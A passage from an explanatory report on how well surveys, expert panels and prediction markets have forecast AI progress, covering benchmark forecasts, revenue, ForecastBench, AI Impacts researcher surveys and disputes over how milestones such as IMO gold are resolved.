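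Respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. The AI Futures Project described it as a naive reading to conclude that the world is therefore on track for 2030. People with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. Epoch AI points out that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid gains on them and still think human-level AI is decades away. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree about timelines partly for this reason, and the results for 2025 can't settle their disagreement.

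### How wide the intervals were

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each of the seven questions about quantities. On each question, between 35% and 39% of those who answered gave a valid interval.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
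| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Overall, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% that calibrated forecasters would achieve. But the OSWorld figure may be too high, because Epoch AI corrected the score after writing its analysis and may have calculated the coverage from the old score.

These percentages measure coverage across many forecasters on a single question, not across one forecaster's intervals on many questions. Everyone who answered the revenue question was forecasting the same outcome, so when growth surprised them, they missed together. Forecasters can therefore be well calibrated in general and still have low coverage on one question, and high coverage on another may be luck. The 906 intervals cover at most seven independent outcomes. The people who gave intervals may also have been more careful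 than those who didn't.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found much clearer signs of overconfidence without waiting for any outcomes. Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning and computer security researcher, had noticed that people with firm opinions about the future of AI would have been just as confident five years earlier. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% intervals. One question was what share of human participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

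Carlini tests for overconfidence by checking how much his readers' intervals overlap. If three people answer 40–60%, 70–80% and 90–95%, at least two must be wrong, because no result can fall inside more than one of these intervals. On the programming question, he found that no outcome could make more than half of his readers right, even though anyone could have guaranteed being right by answering 0–100%. He reports that his readers were overconfident on all the questions.

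Failing this test on a single question would not prove much. Over many questions, about 90% of well-calibrated 90% intervals should contain the outcome. If the highest possible share of intervals containing the outcome is far below 90% on many questions, the group must be overconfident, whatever happens in 2027.

AI Digest's respondents seem to have done better than Carlini's, but differences between the two exercises could explain this. AI Digest asked about one year ahead instead of two or five, gave background figures for each question and made the intervals optional. Carlini's respondents had less information when they guessed, for example, how AI would rank in a programming contest in 2027. An organiser can run Carlini's check as soon as a survey closes and warn users of the forecasts if the intervals barely overlap.

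### Cotra's entries

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and later scored her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. She had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Excitement about o3 can't explain these errors, because she submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, but gives the actual figure as $30.5 billion.

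She noted that this reversed the usual view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. She had the impression that she had made the usual mistake in earlier years, but she had not recorded clear predictions to confirm it.

Her explanation of the revenue error shows how hard it can be to reconstruct one's own reasoning. At first she thought she had forecast total revenue for 2025, because that turned out to be close to $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misunderstanding would have made no difference. With a starting figure of $6.4 billion, the same growth rate would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low, but by less than half as much.

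Cotra finished near the top despite this error because the leaderboard compared her with other people, and most of them had also forecast far too little revenue.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with responses due by 25 January. The questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI helps people with their work). They are about the state of AI at the end of the year, so as of 4 December 2026 they have not yet resolved.

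One question is about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single number. The index has no fixed maximum, which avoids the problem of a benchmark reaching its maximum score during the year. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* follows the survey question, but its prices come from traders, not from the survey's forecasts. The implied chance of a score of at least 170 was 62% in March 2026 and 73% by April.

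Cotra published her own forecasts for the end of 2026 on 14 January, while the survey was open:

| Measure | Value in January 2026 | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
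| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | 4.4 | 4 | −10 to 8 |

Cotra's time horizon forecast soon looked too low. Within two months, she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. The AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI coding agents had also improved faster than it expected. In May, METR added the model Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. Cotra had already said that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately. Her median could therefore be far too low without METR being able to show it.

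Time horizons depend heavily on the required success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 20 April, shortly before METR added Mythos Preview, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was only 1.5 hours. Comparing forecasts of time horizons therefore requires checking which rate each forecaster meant.

Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index looks closer. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the OpenAI model a score of 167, two points below her median forecast, with more than three months of the year left.

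Revenue may already have passed Cotra's median. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Together that is about $135 billion, not counting xAI. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the companies may not calculate revenue the way the survey does. If the figures are accurate, Cotra will have underestimated revenue for the second year running, but this time the outcome will probably be inside her range.

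Cotra also listed ten tasks that AI could not yet do. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier ones by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In a review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she assessed them as of 13 August:

| Subject | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
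| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard, over ten minutes long | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent, original text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Disputed |

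Cotra estimated that such milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table alone offers weaker support for this. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed two or three of the easier ones and perhaps one of the harder ones. That may be somewhat ahead of schedule, but she gave probabilities only for December.

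Two AI models, Fable and Sol, also helped Cotra judge the results. Fable at first counted the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks also makes them easier for AI. Faster progress on this list might therefore overstate progress on work that is harder to describe.

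## Expert panels and surveys of researchers

AI Digest's respondents were people who saw its survey and chose to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead selected experts to invite to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy and colleagues listed candidates in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, concentrating on those policymakers would be most likely to consult. The expanded lists had about 4,000 names, and 280 of these people, or 7%, completed at least one survey. Invited experts could also recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations.

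The few people who accept may hold different views from those who decline. FRI therefore gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who responded less often, and says this left its main conclusions unchanged. But weighting can only correct for differences FRI can observe. If economists who find AI exciting are more likely to join than other economists, weighting by profession won't correct for that.

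The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) plans to continue the monthly surveys for at least three years. Because the same people return, FRI can tell whether a shift in the results comes from participants changing their minds or from different people responding. In the first survey, it asked participants to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. It repeated the question in April and May 2026. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

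Experts on a panel can also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected slightly more progress. The four kinds of experts differed little from one another.

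### FrontierMath

LEAP's largest known forecasting error is on FrontierMath. In 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more.

The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, gives a score of 94% by September 2026, so AI had passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than three years early. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most. The typical panelist therefore probably predicted a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI had reached by the end of 2025.

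A forecast that extended the 2025 trend would still have been too low. The best score rose from 24% to 40.7% in 2025. If the odds of a correct answer had grown by the same factor in 2026, the score would have been about 60% at the end of the year. That rough estimate is 34 points below the score Todd gives for September.

The share of FrontierMath problems that any model had ever solved would have been a better guide for panelists. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reported that no model had scored more than 29% in a single run, but that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. A later model may well reliably solve a problem that earlier models solved only occasionally. Even so, the score in September 2026 was far above the 70% that Epoch AI had considered an upper limit for the models of October 2025.

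### Two figures for LiveCodeBench Pro

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, FRI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030. Todd, however, gives the best score by the end of 2025 as 53%.

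The two figures are compatible, because FRI reported one model's result as a minimum for the eventual answer, while Todd, looking back from October 2026, gave the best score for the year. According to a reader's comment on FRI's results, the set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Todd's figure would fit a system that solved eight (53%), but a different set of problems or a different harness could also explain the gap.

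With only 15 problems, each is worth almost seven percentage points, so luck matters. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time, but eight or more (at least 53%) only about 0.04% of the time. Because researchers test many models, the best score may be partly due to luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a score of 53%.

The same reader argued that GPT-5.2's result was less impressive than it looked. When FRI wrote the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's five solutions added only two to that total. This is a fair point about how far AI capabilities had advanced, but the question was about the best score of a single system, and the median expert forecast of that score was at least 19 points too low.

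### Time horizons, work and revenue

In the survey of April and May 2026, FRI asked two questions about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate:

| Group | Median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Median year for a horizon of eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd, who had forecast six hours, thinks his forecast is on track. The question is still open as of 4 December 2026, and METR's difficulty in measuring long horizons could affect the answer.

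The experts' two medians also imply an oddly sharp slowdown after 2026. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. To reach eight hours only in 2030, it would have to double about every two and a half to three years from the end of 2026. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without checking them against each other. An organiser could show panelists the growth rate their answers imply and ask whether they meant it.

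Forecasters may have overestimated how fast AI use at work would grow, even though their forecast looks too low. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. According to Murphy and colleagues, the survey gave panelists a starting value of 2%, so the panelists expected the share to double. But a later version of the underlying study put the share for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, the share grew by only about 40% from that midpoint.

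Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

These early results may make the panel look more pessimistic than it was, because a forecast for 2030 can already prove too low but not yet too high. Todd also discusses only a small selection of LEAP's questions. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro misses are too large for this to explain, but they don't show how accurate the panel is across all its subjects.

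### A probability or a share of the vote?

The panel will vote on some of LEAP's questions, including one about whether artificial general intelligence exists. A similar question led to a correction soon after FRI published its first results. FRI had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the closest to reality in 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress, which Murphy and colleagues first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

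A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objected that asking panelists how people will vote doesn't reveal how likely the panelists think each scenario is. Suppose every panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of their colleagues to call it rapid. They would all answer 20% for rapid progress even though they believed it had no chance. The predicted vote share would match the probability only if the whole panel could be expected to agree on what had happened. FRI revised both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after the criticism.

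### When AI would match superforecasters

LEAP participants also predicted when AI would become better at forecasting than superforecasters. The question used FRI's ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform that group by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

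In its summary, FRI called the superforecasters "the most bullish group". Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disagreed in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, pointing out that many of the superforecasters thought an early win for AI would mean little. They noted that many questions were about weather, sport or financial data, where fast access to data matters more than judgement. FRI also tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one of them might eventually pass the superforecasters by chance.

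Good Judgment was right that an early date doesn't necessarily show great confidence in AI's forecasting ability. But its objection doesn't change the medians, and FRI had already noted in its summary that people disagreed about how much the milestone would mean.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) projected an earlier date from its own trend line than any of the three groups did. In October 2025, it reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 15 months. FRI projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, which may explain part of the difference between this projection and the panel's dates.

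In March 2026, superforecasters still led AI systems by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index for questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, according to Good Judgment. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

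A test comparing the accuracy of Cassi's system with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these results proves that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a test with limited data can easily miss a real difference. FRI considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

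Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in July 2024 and had barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams beat individuals. FRI acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. The July result is therefore good evidence that AI had caught up with individual superforecasters on this kind of question, but much weaker evidence about teams that keep updating their forecasts.

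Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems are copying market prices. FRI had found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the prices it was shown. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, explains that FRI adjusts market scores for difficulty using the squared error of the market price. A system that copied every price exactly would therefore get an adjusted score of zero. The superforecasters did better, with a squared error about 0.017 lower than the market's.

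Cassi's system therefore could not have ranked above the superforecasters on market questions in July, as it did, just by copying the market. But the superforecasters' lead over the market comes from only 57 resolved questions, so a system that mostly followed the market and made a few lucky changes could rank highly.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and that the contest did not test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier, its author had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political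 questions.

If an AI system clearly beats the superforecasters' standard before 2028, all three groups in LEAP will have predicted dates that were too late. The superforecasters will have been the closest, although their forecasts of AI benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were less accurate than the AI experts'.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts began its surveys of AI researchers in 2016. Each time, it has asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance:

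| Survey | Respondents | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

These dates depend partly on a statistical model. Respondents give a few combinations of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Analysts' choices at both steps can affect the date.

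The way AI Impacts asked the question made a bigger difference. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year machines could do every task, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The dates are 56 years apart even though an occupation consists of tasks. AI Impacts doesn't know why, though differences in definitions and wording may be part of the reason.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but we can look at how they changed. The date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, in three revisions that all went in the same direction. People who make full use of the available evidence should not be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts next, so this pattern could mean that respondents underused the evidence. It is weak evidence of that, because three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The respondents also changed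 from survey to survey, which may explain part of the shift.

### Milestones that came early and late

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, some of which can be checked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median dates from 2016 with what had happened by about 2023. These are some of its judgements:

| Task | Median date in the 2016 survey | When AI achieved it |
|---|---|---|
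| Sort previously unknown objects into classes | Mid-2020 | 2021 |
| Build a 3D model of a scene from a video | 2026 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2022 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | Not yet |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | Not yet |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Not yet |
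| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | Not yet |

AI achieved some tasks in the table before their median forecast dates and others after. However, as in Dillon's review of Metaculus, a task with a median date of 2026 could only count as achieved by 2023 if it came early, so tasks whose median dates had already passed are a fairer test. Among these, AI sorted objects about a year late, and Asterisk judged that it had missed the date for telephone banking. These examples don't suggest that researchers were generally too pessimistic about everyday tasks.

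The surveys' wording makes such judgements uncertain. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make it work within a year, whether or not it chooses to. If no laboratory has built a system that matches people at telephone banking, someone still has to decide whether one could have. Informed judges could reasonably disagree, and a task may be marked "not yet" only because nobody tried it.

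The researchers' forecasts for mathematics seem to have been decades too late. In the first survey, they expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top journal by 2066. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that by 2023 they expected this to take another 22 years, until 2045. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians have solved one. In the 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, though mathematicians had not yet confirmed the proof. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

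LEAP's experts were less pessimistic about the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, they gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median as 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, so unlike the researchers in AI Impacts' survey, they expected this to happen before 2040. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since helping with a proof is easier than producing one alone. LEAP also asked for the chance by a given date instead of the date itself, and its panelists answered at least eight months later, after AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

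The panelists' written reasons help explain the low forecasts. Many pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others thought that Olympiad problems, which gifted students can solve in an afternoon with known methods, revealed little about problems that can take up a whole career. Those with higher forecasts often cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the seven. The median expert gave a 10% chance for 2027, and Todd gave 7%. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up and counts under LEAP's rules, the median forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81.

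Some of the milestones in the 2023 survey are not yet due. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 to several tasks, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

AI Impacts collected the answers to its 2024 survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, by which time many of the respondents might have answered differently. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names. These researchers may know the most about unreleased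 models.

### Biosecurity experts and a laboratory trial

Biosecurity experts also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, they forecast when AI would reach a certain result on a virology test. AI reached it years earlier than they expected.

However, an AI that does well on a test may not help someone in a laboratory. An untrained person may have the right instructions and still fail because they mishandle the materials or don't notice when something has gone wrong. In a laboratory trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues found that AI gave novices no significant help.

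The experts' mistake about the virology test therefore doesn't show that they also underestimated how much AI helps novices do laboratory work. AI may still give some help, since the trial could have missed a modest effect if it had too few participants, and newer models may be more useful than the ones tested. Organisers of forecasts about this risk should ask separately about test scores and about what novices achieve in the laboratory.

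## Deciding whether a milestone has been reached

A forecaster's record on milestones depends partly on whoever resolves the questions. If the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) decides that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count, and nothing else qualifies in time, the median LEAP expert's forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.81.

### Who decides, and how to object

Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, so administrators may annul the question.

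A Metaculus user who spots a flaw in the criteria, or thinks a resolution is wrong, can tag the administrators in a comment. If nobody mentioned the flaw while the question was open, Metaculus demands stronger evidence from anyone who complains after it closes. The company can clarify the criteria of an open question and correct a mistaken resolution later, but users can't appeal to anyone outside the company. Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells question writers not to give themselves or other users the power to decide how a question resolves.

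Metaculus also annuls questions that have no realistic way of resolving "no". Suppose a question asks whether any company has secretly built an AI that can do a certain task. A leak could prove that one has, but hardly anything could prove that none has. If the only possible results were "yes" and annulment, everyone should forecast 99.9%, because Metaculus would score them only if the question resolved "yes".

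A question may also ask about an event that has already happened. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. Facebook had done so before the question opened, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. The same problem could arise if an AI company privately reaches a milestone before a question opens and announces it afterward.

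Metaculus' *Question Checklist* treats a question that names a source as being about the true answer, not about what that source will publish, unless the question's author says otherwise. This allows administrators to replace a source that has disappeared or become inadequate.

On Manifold, the creator of a market decides how it resolves, and can choose a percentage instead of cancelling the market. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A* recommends doing this if an event partly happened, so a creator who thinks that something "counts as 75% YES" can pay out on that basis. Polymarket and Metaculus offer cruder outcomes. For example, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten was especially disappointed when a favourite question for 2025, about AI and a Starbucks order, was annulled.

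### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have left it short of gold.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), coordinators of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded its system's solutions by the criteria they use for students. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its proofs and required them to agree on every score. OpenAI called its system an experimental model and said it wouldn't release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

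*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes an objection by the mathematician Terence Tao. He argued that students who might not reliably win bronze under exam conditions could win gold if they had several days for each problem, if their team leader submitted only the best of six solutions, or if the team could quietly withdraw after a bad result. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method in advance.

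OpenAI said that its system had no tools or internet access and kept to the students' time limits. Google's system also kept to the time limits, but Google had given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. Official grading shows that Google's proofs were correct, but not that the system worked under the same conditions as a student. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's points but considers them relevant mainly to comparisons between AI systems, since almost all high-school students would still score zero with most of that help.

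In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress than he did. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. They bet for credibility, not money. A "yes" would give Yudkowsky a log score 0.69 better than Christiano's, although both thought gold unlikely.

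They took their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win gold, but dropped its requirement that developers release the AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky called that requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle". The remaining condition was that an AI "built before the IMO" had to win gold within the time limits.

Manifold's large market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* tracked the bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and would resolve "yes" if "either Eliezer or Paul" acknowledged success. Months before the 2025 contest, traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. One said yes, if the model had never seen them. Another replied that the model had to exist before the contest. A third worried that one of the bettors might admit he had lost on the wording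 but claim he had been right in spirit. Christiano ruled in the same discussion that only the 2025 contest would now count.

Metaculus seems to have been more lenient about the International Olympiad in Informatics. It resolved *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) to 3 February 2025, months before that year's contest. One of the Manifold traders had cited the question's criteria as a precedent for using an earlier year's problems.

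Christiano also explained in advance how he would judge a claim:

- A company could grade its own solutions, and he would accept the result "as long as it looks defensible".
- The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a company didn't disclose the time and its method seemed to need a lot of computing power, he would assume that it had taken longer.
- The company had to choose its system before seeing the problems. It couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best, but the system could generate many proofs and pick one itself.
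- If the attempt came within a week of the contest, he would presume that nobody had adjusted the system to fit the problems.

He set no condition about releasing the model, so OpenAI's announcement met most of his terms as far as anyone outside the company could tell. The market rose from about 40% to 93%. One commenter on the bet still thought the announcement alone didn't meet its standard. According to a later comment, the market resolved "yes", with Christiano confirming. Yudkowsky had originally said the capability would exist "by end of 2025", but because success came in July, nobody had to decide whether a later attempt would have counted.

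Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his definition is usually the sixth. Neither system solved the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the date, since the same systems could have missed gold on a harder set of problems.

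**Other questions, other answers.** When it counted the July results for the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute referred to "gold-level performance", without distinguishing between the two kinds of grading. Other questions had conditions that these results could not meet:

| Question | Decisive condition | Result or status |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI wins gold | FRI counted July 2025 |
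| Main Manifold market | Built before the contest, and one of the bettors acknowledges it | Yes |
| Second Manifold market | "Publicly accessible" before the contest | No |
| Metaculus | "Open-source AI" | Still open in August 2025, median August 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Publicly-available LLM" | Still open in October 2025, median July 2026 |
| Polymarket | "Any AI gets a gold medal", with two named sources | Last listed trades put "yes" at 0.1% |

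The two Metaculus questions are *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) and *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*. Anyone who quoted either one that autumn as a forecast of when AI would reach gold would have been describing something that, as most people understand it, had already happened.

The second Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), also led to a dispute. The creator resolved it "no" on 29 July because an independent evaluation had found no public model close to gold. A trader pointed to a paper in which careful prompting had produced gold-level answers from an existing public model. The creator objected that the prompts contained hints and that anyone who knew the solutions could steer a model towards them. The creator offered "yes" traders double their lost winnings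 if the same prompts also produced gold on the 2026 problems, which seems a fair test of whether the prompts had relied on knowledge of the 2025 answers.

Polymarket's contract is the hardest to defend. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces the contract, whose opening sentence requires only that "any AI gets a gold medal". The ordinary reading favours "yes", especially after the official grading of Google's proofs. But the contract then names the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its resolution source. The prize is for a publicly shared model and the challenge was for an open-source one, so neither was likely to recognise Google or OpenAI. A "yes" trader could reply that the contract makes a win in either competition sufficient, not necessary. Traders evidently expected the narrower reading to prevail, since they were paying 99.9 cents for "no". Orrery's *AI wins IMO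 gold medal in 2026* shows that Polymarket reused the wording for 2026, in a market that runs until 31 December.

Manifold appears to have been more cautious when real prizes were involved. In December 2024, it cancelled what seems to have been a prize version of its main market. When a trader asked why, someone replied on Manifold that the criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market".

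### "Weakly general AI" on Metaculus

The Olympiad at least takes place every year. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which the user Anthony posted, partly depends on a competition that no longer exists. It asks for a "single unified software system" that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", which means persuading judges in conversation that it is human
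- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must be a single integrated program, rather than four separate programs behind one menu. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing in the game.

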